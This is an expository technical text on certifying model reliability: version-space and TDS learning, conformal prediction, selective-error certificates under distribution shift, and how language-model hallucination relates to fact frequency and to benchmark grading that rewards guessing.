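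Together, many such tests divide the possible inputs into regions. In some regions, the TDS learner accepts and supplies a classifier. In others, nearly all inputs come from the test source, and the selector rejects them. In the remaining regions, nearly all inputs come from the training source, so mistakes there have little effect on the test error.

Because of the equivalence, known obstacles to one kind of learning also apply to the other. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces that assumes nothing about the training source would solve the long-standing open problem of learning, from random examples, rules made of several "and" conditions joined by "or". However, Klivans and colleagues find an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

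Assumptions about the training source also help. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, fit a classifier and then filter the test inputs. Among the inputs with a given predicted label, they look for a polynomial that takes large values much more often on the test set than on the training set. The selector rejects the inputs with those large values, and the search repeats. Each round removes a larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs, so the selector still accepts most inputs from the training source. The running time is polynomial in the number of variables when the rule combines a fixed number of halfspaces and the training inputs come from a log-concave source, a case no earlier PQ algorithm covered.

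Their guarantee depends heavily on how well the rules fit. If λ_train and λ_test are the two parts of λ, and the selector may reject a share η of training-source inputs, then the share of test inputs that are both accepted and wrong is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε.

If λ_train, λ_test and opt are all 1%, the bound is 21% plus ε for η = 10%, and 5% plus ε for η = 50%. Even slightly imperfect labels can therefore force a choice between a weak guarantee and frequent rejections. In some simple cases, no PQ learner can avoid an error or rejection rate of at least the order of √λ_train, which is 10% here.

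### Poisoned data and manipulated scores

All of these guarantees can fail if an attacker can change the training data (known as poisoning). Suppose the true cutoff for the six training examples is 4.5, and an attacker relabels the example at 5 as negative. Cutoffs between 5 and 6 still fit the altered data perfectly, so the version space is not empty. All of these cutoffs label 4.8 as negative, so the learner certifies that label even though the correct one is positive.

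A developer who knows that the attacker changed at most one label can keep every cutoff that makes at most one mistake. The surviving cutoffs then lie between 2 and 7 and include the true one, so the learner declines to answer at 4.8. This protection requires a limit on the number of changes. An attacker who can add fifty negative examples at 4.8 gives the wrong answer strong support, just as a labelling mistake shared by all the experts does. Balcan and colleagues cite earlier work that defines reliable learners for poisoned data.

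An attacker who alters inputs can also target a score separately from the output. The classifier of cats, dogs and trucks from an earlier section gave an image the logits 5, 2 and 1. A small change to the image that raised all three logits equally would lower the energy, perhaps below the threshold for a warning, without affecting the output. A change that swapped the first two logits would switch the output from "cat" to "dog" without affecting the highest probability, the entropy or the energy. The definitions of these scores don't rule out either change.

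A detector that withstood such attacks would be nearly as hard to build as a classifier that did, as Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a detector and classifier together accept and correctly classify an input, and either flag or correctly classify every altered version within a distance ε of it. One can then build a second classifier that correctly labels every version within ε/2 without flagging any. If the detector accepts the altered input, the second classifier returns the first classifier's output. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of the altered input for one that the detector accepts, and returns the first classifier's output for that input.

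The search always succeeds, because the original input is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted input that the search finds is within ε of the original, so its output is correct too. The result shows only that such a classifier is possible, because the search may take far too long in practice. It is still useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector is said to stop all changes up to some size on 90% of cases, that implies a classifier that is right on 90% of cases under changes half as large. The claim deserves suspicion if nobody has come close to building such a classifier.

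Some methods instead prove a limit on how much a network's confidence can change near a given input. Suppose the logits of a two-class network differ by 3 at some input, and a calculation shows that this difference can change by at most 20 per unit of distance. The confidence is 0.95 at the input and at least 0.88 within a distance of 0.05. Within 0.15 the guarantee falls to 0.5, and beyond that the predicted class may change. The guarantee therefore covers only a small region around one input, and a confident output can be wrong throughout that region.

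Even these local properties are hard to verify. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, note that verifying a ReLU network exactly can take time exponential in the number of its units. Faster methods compute safe bounds, but they may fail to confirm a property that holds.

### How far this applies to deep networks

For a deep network, the natural collection of rules is every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights. This collection may well contain the true rule or a close approximation, but it is so flexible that the data prove very little. Suppose the network can fit all the training examples plus one new image, whatever label we give that image. The version space then contains a rule for each label, so the image has no certificate. If this holds for every new image, the agreement region contains only the training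 images.

Balcan and colleagues suggest a practical search based on this idea, which looks for the point nearest to the test input that two models can label in opposite ways while both still fit the training data well. For linear rules, an exact version of the search gives a lower bound on the reliability radius. But a numerical solver that stops before finding the nearest such point returns too large a distance, which may overstate the radius. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to implement their learner efficiently for neural networks.

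TDS learning has come closer to neural networks because it only has to certify an average. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural network regression. These algorithms need no assumption about the test inputs, but they do need a limit on how large the test labels can be. If the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further technical condition, the algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (which use a smooth S-shaped function) runs in polynomial time.

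The bound on the algorithm's running time grows steeply with network depth. For a general class of networks with t layers, whose units can't amplify changes in their input, the bound has 2^(t−1) in its exponent, which is about 560 trillion at 50 layers. This is only an upper bound for one method, so a faster algorithm may exist. The certificate applies to the model that the algorithm produces by a form of polynomial regression, not to a network trained in the usual way. The guarantee is relative to the best error that any network in the class could achieve.

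Gokavarapu and colleagues try to certify an existing network under an input shift. They measure the shift by ρ, the average distance that inputs must move to turn the training source into the new one. They compute L, a limit on how fast the loss can change when an input moves and its label stays the same. They claim that the new error is at most the old error plus ρL.

The claim is false as stated. A model that always outputs "positive" has L = 0, so the claim implies that its error never rises. But if 90% of cases are positive in the training source and 10% are positive in the new one, its error rises from 10% to 90%. The proof does not account for the right answer differing from one input to another. Repairing the bound would require a limit on how quickly the right answers change as the inputs change, and analyzing the network alone cannot provide that limit.

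## What can a statistical certificate promise?

Proof by elimination needs a known set of rules that the training data can narrow down, but the functions a deep network can compute are too varied for that. Statistical certificates avoid this problem by treating the model as a black box. Developers run the finished model on fresh cases from the setting where people will use it and compare its outputs with the true answers. They can then prove a limit on how often the model will be wrong on later cases from the same source. This works for any model, but it only limits the error rate over many cases and doesn't prove any single output correct.

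### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers instead of one, such as "nevus or melanoma" for a lesion. The developers choose the set coverage, which is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction. It needs n labelled calibration cases that played no part in training. If α is the share of misses the developers will accept, the steps are:

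1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the answer y fits the input x badly according to the model. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability it gives to y.
2. Compute the score of each calibration case, using its true answer.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest, and let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input x, return every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

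With 19 calibration cases and an α of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.88, the set for a new lesion contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.12. For the lesion in the first section, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the two diagnoses at 0.70 and 0.15.

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. If there are no ties, the score of the new case's true answer is equally likely to take any position among the 20 scores. The set contains the true answer exactly when that score is among the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. In general, the probability lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With fewer than nine calibration cases and α = 10%, the position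 in step 3 is higher than n, so the set has to include every answer.

This proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. Even if the scores are random noise, the sets reach 90% coverage by including about 90% of all possible answers at random. A better model reaches the same coverage with smaller sets. But the calibration cases have to be new to the model. The first section's rule, which memorised its training labels, would give every training case a score of 0, so calibrating on those cases would set q to 0 and make the sets far too small.

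Any of the uncertainty scores from earlier sections can help to shape the sets. In regression, developers can use

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / u(x),

where f(x) is the prediction and u(x) is an uncertainty score, such as the spread of an ensemble. The set is then the interval f(x) ± q·u(x). Calibration corrects an uncertainty score that is too low overall. It does less for rare mistakes. Near the reversed label in the Gaussian process example, the error was about 20 times the standard deviation. If more than about 10% of calibration cases were like that, q would rise to about 20 and every interval would become very wide. If only 2% were, q might hardly change, and the intervals at those inputs would still miss the true value.

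The 90% guarantee applies to all sets together, so sets with a single answer can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose half of the sets contain one answer and include the truth 84% of the time, while the other half are larger and include it 96% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, yet 16% of the single answers are wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each set size to detect this. Some sets may also be empty. If q were 0.25, an answer would need a probability of at least 0.75 to enter the set, and the lesion above would have no candidate diagnosis.

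The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, while a hospital has only one. With 1,000 calibration cases, a hospital's coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. With 100 cases, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points by Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, so coverage of 86% would not be unusual.

### Good coverage on average, poor coverage for some

Suppose 900 of 1,000 users belong to group A and 100 to group B, and the sets contain the true answer for 855 users in group A and 45 in group B. Coverage is then 95% in group A and 45% in group B, but it is 90% overall and the conformal guarantee holds.

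This can happen because the method uses the same q for everyone. Suppose a regression model's errors follow bell curves centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 3.3 in group B. For intervals of constant width, the pooled errors give a q of about 1.96, which produces the 95% and 45% above. Covering 90% of each group would require intervals of ±1.64 in group A and ±5.4 in group B. An uncertainty score 3.3 times as high in group B would widen the intervals there by the right amount, but the guarantee doesn't require such a score.

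A user would prefer a guarantee for their own case:

P(true answer is in the set | input x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why nobody can usefully achieve this without assumptions about the source. They credit the basic theorem to Vovk in 2012 and to Lei and Wasserman in 2014. The theorem applies to regression methods that meet the condition for every possible source, at all inputs except a set with probability zero. Such a method's intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input whenever the source gives no single input a positive probability.

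*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose a method uses 1,000 labelled cases and α = 10% to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Let x be any patient and y any absurd answer, such as a fall of 1,000 mmHg. Suppose a second data source is identical to the real one, except that one case in 100 million is patient x with answer y. Under the second source, y is the true answer for x, so the method must include it with probability at least 90%.

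But the chance that 1,000 cases from the second source include the extra case is at most 1 in 100,000. If they don't include it, they look just like cases from the real source. The method must therefore include the absurd answer under the real source too, with probability at least 89.999%. Making the extra case rarer brings this minimum as close to 90% as we like, and the same argument works for every other answer. A method that ignored the data and returned all possible answers nine times out of ten, and an empty set otherwise, would be no less informative.

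The theorem applies even when the real source is simple and smooth, because the method's guarantee must also hold for sources that are not. Developers who assume smoothness can approach the right coverage at each input as the data grow. The certificates near training examples in the previous section relied on the same kind of assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) still describes the theorem as a fundamental limit on attempts to go beyond average coverage.

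### What guarantees for groups can recover

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 1 − α coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. An easy way to meet it is to keep the overall miss rate at or below αδ. Then even if all the misses fall in one group of size δ, that group's miss rate is at most α. For 90% coverage in every group of at least 10%, this means 99% coverage overall. With normally distributed errors, the intervals widen from ±1.64 standard deviations to ±2.58. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this if it must meet the requirement for every possible group of at least that size.

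If the developers name the groups in advance, they can compute a separate q from the calibration cases in each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the set coverage is then at least 1 − α in every group. In the example above, group B would get its wider intervals. Each group needs at least nine calibration cases at α = 10%, and the developers must define the groups without looking at the calibration answers. Within each group, the guarantee still holds only on average.

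The groups can also be defined by the true answer. A hospital could compute q from its calibration melanomas alone and include "melanoma" in the set for a new lesion whenever its score is at most q. The sets for at least 90% of melanomas would then include "melanoma", however rare melanomas are. If the classifier often misses melanomas, the sets for many nevi would also include "melanoma".

For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute a q for each sufficiently large group that contains the new input, then use the highest. The groups might be all sets of patients within some distance of a given point. The intervals are close to the best of their kind if the collection of groups has a low VC dimension compared with the number of calibration cases. If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, the simple solution above is again essentially the best, at least for guarantees that cover all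 exchangeable data. With d features, groups defined by distance have a VC dimension of d + 1. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 1,000 labelled cases would not be enough to guarantee useful coverage in all such groups.

### Limiting false alarms about unfamiliar inputs

Conformal methods can also set the threshold for a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with any score for unfamiliarity, such as the Mahalanobis distance, and n calibration inputs from the familiar source. These inputs don't need labels. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

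p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs scoring at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

If 9 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as x, its p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. By the earlier argument about positions, a new input from the familiar source has at most probability t of getting a p-value of t or less. A system that warns whenever the p-value is at most 0.05 therefore gives false alarms on at most 5% of familiar inputs, on average over calibration sets.

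The guarantee doesn't limit the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system misses, because the calibration set contains no such inputs. In an earlier experiment, the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. P-values based on that distance would still be valid, but if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a system with a 5% false alarm rate would detect only about 6.5% of the dogs.

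A p-value also isn't the probability that the input is familiar. In the earlier example, where 1% of inputs came from new classes, 86% of the detector's warnings were about familiar inputs. Bates and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of familiar inputs among those flagged, at or below a chosen level r. The procedure sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest is at most kr/m, and flags the inputs with the k lowest p-values.

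This may leave the system with no warnings. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 0.001. In a batch of 10,000 with r = 10%, the procedure must flag either no inputs or at least 100, because flagging k inputs requires 0.001 ≤ k × 0.1/10,000. A larger calibration set would lower the 100-input minimum.

Tests on whole batches need further care because all the p-values depend on the same calibration inputs. Fisher's method is a standard way to combine p-values into one test of whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that when the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, this test gives false alarms about 20.5% of the time if it is designed to give them 5% of the time. One remedy is to adjust the threshold. Another is to use stricter p-values, which Bates and colleagues construct so that the false alarm limits hold for at least a chosen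 share of calibration sets, such as 95%. Tests that use these p-values sometimes detect fewer outliers.

### Certifying the error rate among answered cases

A developer may prefer to certify the selective error of a system that abstains on doubtful inputs. Suppose the model, the score and the threshold are all fixed, and the system answers n fresh labelled cases, E of them wrongly. If its true selective error were α, the probability of E errors or fewer would be

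F(E) = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to E,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. A higher true error would make so few errors even less likely. If F(E) is at most 5%, the developer can certify a selective error of at most α with 95% confidence. This means that among systems whose true error exceeds α, at most 5% would pass the test by luck.

If the system makes no errors, F(0) is (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 10%, 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, so 29 correct answers are enough to get below 0.05. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 correct answers. The table shows how many answered cases the test needs if the system makes a few mistakes.

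| Errors observed | Cases to certify at most 10% | Cases to certify at most 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

In the first section's example of ten images, a threshold of 0.22 left four answers, all correct. The observed selective error was therefore zero, but four correct answers certify only that the true selective error is at most 53%.

The developer must fix the threshold before seeing the test cases. Trying twenty thresholds and keeping the best would give an unsafe system twenty chances to pass. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a known method that allows several thresholds. The developer tests a planned threshold first, then increasingly lenient ones in a fixed order until one fails, and keeps the last one that passed. This method can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its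 test. The probability of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds come after it.

### When a safe system cannot get a certificate

A system can have an error rate below the certified limit and still fail the test. If the test certifies an error rate of at most 10% only when there are no errors in 29 answers, a system with a true selective error of 5% passes with probability 0.95²⁹, or 23%. It would therefore fail about three times out of four.

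Priye and colleagues calculate that 179 answered cases give an 80% chance of success for one group of users. Certifying several groups separately takes more cases, because each certificate is another opportunity for an unsafe group to pass by luck. To limit the probability of any false certificate to 5%, the method divides that 5% equally among the groups, so each of fifty groups is allowed a 0.1% probability of a false certificate.

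| Number of groups | True selective error | Cases needed per group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Adding groups slowly raises the number of answered cases needed per group, although fifty groups still need 22,500 in total. A true error rate close to the limit raises the number much more. Going from a 5% to a 9% error rate shrinks the gap to the 10% limit from five percentage points to one and raises the number of cases thirtyfold. The number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, which accounts for a factor of 25 of that increase.

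Priye and colleagues measured the effect on four tasks, each with one trained model. The table shows the average answer rate under certificates with a total failure probability of 10%. For each limit on the selective error, the first figure is for a single certificate covering all cases, and the second is for a separate certificate for each group.

| Task | Accuracy without abstaining | Groups | Answer rate, error limit 20% | Answer rate, error limit 10% |
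|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocking toxic comments | 89% | 5 | 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.85 |
| Classifying skin lesions | 86% | 7 | 1.00 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.46 |
| Calling software tools | 83% | 4 | 0.79 / 0.41 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| Recommending films | 76% | 18 | 0.65 / 0.47 | 0.32 / 0.04 |

The tool-calling model, a language model that chooses software functions, is wrong 17% of the time. Although this is within the 20% limit, its average answer rate was only 79%, probably because 17% is too close to the limit to certify reliably with the cases available. At a 10% limit, the lesion classifier answers about half of the cases. The answer rate also depends on the uncertainty score. If the score can't separate correct outputs from wrong ones, no threshold gives a low selective error.

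Merging groups leaves more cases for each certificate, and Priye and colleagues developed ways to choose which groups to merge. But a certificate for a merged group can be hard to use. If "melanoma" and "nevus" outputs were merged, the certificate would limit only their combined error rate, and frequent errors on "melanoma" outputs could go unnoticed among the many nevi. In one data set of requests to a digital assistant, Priye and colleagues forbade merges across 18 kinds of everyday task. The answer rate fell by 0.17 to 0.25, and on average fewer than six of the 18 kinds had any certified answers.

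### Limiting the expected loss

Some mistakes are worse than others. A system that outlines tumours may miss 2% of a tumour or half of it, and a count of right and wrong outputs ignores the difference. Conformal risk control limits the average of any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be the level of caution and Lᵢ(λ) the loss on calibration case i. The developer picks the least cautious λ for which

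L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1 ≤ (n + 1)α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. If the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next case is at most α.

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, n = 29 and α = 10%, the right-hand side is 3, so conformal risk control accepts a setting with two misses. The binomial test allows no misses at the same limit because its guarantee is stricter. Conformal risk control limits the loss averaged over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can lead to a loss above the limit. The binomial test gives 95% confidence that the error rate of the system at hand is below the limit.

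Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, noticed that the method usually leaves part of its allowance unused. With 50 calibration cases and α = 15%, for example, the allowance is 7.65. If each loss is 0 or 1, the developer can accept six misses, which together with the added 1 use 7 of the allowance and leave 0.65 unused. Bai and Ramdas calculate the unused part for every possible completed sample and spread it over the n + 1 cases. The new rule is never more cautious than the old one, and the guarantee still holds.

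They tested it on CIFAR-100, where the system could return a broad category when it was unsure of the exact class. With 50 calibration images and a limit of 15%, the average loss rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average set shrank by 17.2%, from 10.77 labels to 8.92. The method needs exchangeable cases and a loss that the developer can calculate for every level of caution and every possible answer.

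Selective error doesn't fit this framework directly, because it can fall when a system answers more inputs, as in the example of ten images. The share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly does fit, since answering fewer inputs can never raise it. But, as with PQ learning, a low limit on that share allows a much higher selective error if the system answers few inputs.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives both kinds of guarantee for a finite number of cases, including for losses that vary continuously. The method uses e-values, which are non-negative numbers calculated from the data. If the hypothesis being tested is true, an e-value is at most 1 on average, so a large one is evidence against the hypothesis. Like the other conformal methods, this one relies on calibration cases that represent the cases to come.

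### When the inputs or the right answers change

All these certificates can fail if the source changes after calibration. Weighted conformal methods, which Tibshirani and others introduced in 2019, correct for an input shift by giving each calibration case a weight:

w(x) = probability of x in the new source / probability of x in the old source.

Suppose 90 of 100 calibration lesions are pigmented and 10 are not, but half of all lesions at a new clinic are unpigmented. Each pigmented calibration lesion gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each unpigmented one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the 10 unpigmented lesions carry half of the total weight of 100.

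The threshold q is now the lowest score for which the calibration cases at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, which includes the new input's own weight. For a new unpigmented lesion, the total is 105, so the cases above q and the new input can together weigh at most 10.5. The new input weighs 5, which leaves room for only one unpigmented calibration case above q. The coverage guarantee for the new clinic therefore depends heavily on ten cases.

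The method requires correct weights and the same rule linking inputs to answers in both places. Any kind of input that occurs at the new clinic must also be possible in the old source, because weighting cannot make up for lesions that never occur in the old source.

Priye and colleagues tested certified systems under shift, using requests to a digital assistant from the CLINC150 data set. Some requests are out of scope, meaning the assistant has no function for them. These made up 6.25% of the original pool, and the limit on selective error was 10%. When the out-of-scope share rose to 30%, precision (the share of answers that are correct) fell to 0.753.

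This can happen even if the system treats each kind of request as before. Suppose it answers 80% of in-scope requests and gets 95% of those answers right, but also answers half of out-of-scope requests and gets all of those wrong. If 6.25% of requests are out of scope, 91% of its answers are correct, but if that share rises to 30%, only 75% are.

Reweighting the calibration cases with the true shares of the two kinds of request restored precision to 0.935, but the answer rate was only 0.455. When Priye and colleagues estimated the weights instead, the answer rate was 0.687 and precision was 0.867, below the target of 0.90. Developers rarely know the true weights, so the second result is probably closer to what they would get in practice.

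Reweighting can't correct for a rule shift. If the inputs arrive in the same proportions as before, every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. To simulate a rule shift, Priye and colleagues turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests. With a shift of 5%, recalibrating on new labels restored precision to 0.913 at an answer rate of 0.517. With a shift of 10%, the system could not certify any threshold, so it abstained on every request.

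Developers can recalibrate only after they notice the change. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and raised an alarm if the results changed significantly. It detected a rule shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If each probe is one request, the monitor had about 100 labels. At an error rate of 5%, the number of errors in 100 labels varies by about two from sample to sample, and the shift adds only two or three errors.

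## Can a language model tell whether its data support an answer?

Priye and colleagues could test their systems because they had labelled cases from a known source. A chatbot takes questions on any subject, so no single collection of test questions represents what people will ask it. Developers also mostly do not disclose the vast amounts of text they train language models on, so users can't check whether that text contains the answer to their question.

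"Unfamiliar" is harder to define for questions than for photographs. A request for an obscure researcher's birthday has the same form as many questions in the training text, but the text may not contain the date. A model would probably get Einstein's birthday right even if the question were worded in a way nobody had used before. A score based on the distance between questions would be misleading in both cases. Support for an answer can also come from the training text, from documents supplied with the question, or from both.

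### Facts that appear only once in training

Hallucinations are plausible false statements from a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links them to facts that are rare in the training text. Its theorem concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns how probable each piece of text is. Pretraining produces a base model.

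They first compare producing true statements with recognising them. Let V be a set of true statements and E a set of plausible false ones. In the recognition test, half of the statements come from the training source, which contains only true ones, and half are random picks from E. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. If its error rate on the test is r, then the share of false statements among those it produces, err, satisfies

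err ≥ 2r − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training source give to the accepted statements.

In the proof, 2r is the sum of the share of E that the model accepts and the probability that the training source produces a statement the model rejects. Each accepted false statement has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the model produces such statements at least as often as their share of E. The model also produces rejected statements about as often as the source does, with a difference of δ in probability. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E| under the model, so the true ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest are false.

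A model cannot recognize facts that follow no pattern and never appeared in training. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common these facts are using an idea from Alan Turing. The chance that the next item in a sample is new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If ten statements about birthdays mention Einstein five times, Curie three times and two other people once each, about 2/10 of further statements will concern someone new.

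Suppose each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and at least m wrong ones. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the error rate is at least 18.0% minus δ. With a million examples the bound falls to 7.7% minus δ, and with 10,000 it is negative, which is too low to be informative. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or "I don't know" replies, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

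A model may get a birthday right even if it appeared only once in the training text. The number of birthdays that appeared once matters because it indicates how many never appeared at all.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that questions come from the same source as in training, and that each fact can be stated in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, because otherwise a model could infer some answers missing from its training data.

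The most important condition is that δ is small. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ. A system that looks up answers in a fixed list and declines every other question also has a large δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's fit to the training text. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, doesn't necessarily keep δ small, so the theorem doesn't show that hallucinations are inevitable in finished products.

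Language models make some errors that are not caused by missing facts. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1, which can be found by counting the letters in the question. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Language models also repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text, in which case the data support the wrong answer.

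### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains after post-training to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are graded this way.

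Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40. The second guesses, and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. The second model scores 70 and the first scores 60, although the first gives no wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing benchmarks. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

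p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a mistake costs one point, so the guessing model's score drops to 40. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points and the score is −200. The model that abstains scores 60 in both cases.

The model must be given the target, because the best set of questions to answer depends on it. Access to a search engine does not remove the problem, since a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy under the usual grading, but it doesn't show how much of any actual model's guessing comes from that grading.

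### Accuracy rises with the frequency of a fact

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between frequency and accuracy by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service compared the references with library databases, and another language model judged their relevance. Each reference received a score between 0 and 1 for being both real and relevant.

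For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the scores roughly followed the formula

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19,

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The table shows what the formula predicts for the most and least common topics in the study.

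| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Larger and newer models show the same gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest average score, 0.85, while GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between 0.76 and 0.81. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, so an average over many topics can hide poor results on rare ones.

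The failures can look like ordinary references. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, cited the same 1971 book with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname "Smith" in its references for all 24 topics. Larger models more often named a real paper but got some of the details wrong.

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores, so it can't show whether a particular reference is right. S is also only a proxy for frequency in the training text, which Smith and colleagues could not inspect. Their instructions asked for ten references and forbade commentary, which made models less likely to indicate that they could not supply ten correct ones. The scores measure what models produce under those instructions, and a model that could abstain might make fewer errors.

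If a model's training text is public, researchers can count how often a fact appears in it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises both with how often a person or thing appears in the text and with how often the particular name used in the question appears. A model may therefore answer a question about a person correctly under one name and incorrectly under a rarer one.

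*NanoKnow* (2026) links two sets of questions to the training text of nanochat, a small open model. In all but the smallest version of the model, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers were frequent in that text as on those whose answers were rare. When the researchers supplied documents with the questions, accuracy still rose with frequency, but more slowly, so documents can make up for some of the support missing from training.

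Tracing an answer to the training text does not prove it correct. The method in *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact as present if the two things it connects appear in the same sentence. A sentence that mentions Einstein and Princeton would count as support for "Einstein died in Princeton", even if it described a lecture he gave there. A stricter search could find the exact claim, but that claim might still be false.

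### Sampling several answers

A user without access to the training text can ask the model the same question several times. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations in a 2024 *Nature* paper.

The method samples several answers with some randomness, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. A second model usually does the grouping, putting two answers together if each follows from the other. If ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two, the semantic entropy is

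−0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 1.49 bits.

Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can state one answer in many ways. Ten differently worded sentences that all name Paris as the capital of France have a semantic entropy of 0, but counting each wording separately would give an entropy of 3.32 bits.

Semantic entropy works well on guesses that vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, which have an entropy of 1.58 bits. But ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just like ten identical correct ones. Repeated wrong answers are likely when the training text repeats a misconception.

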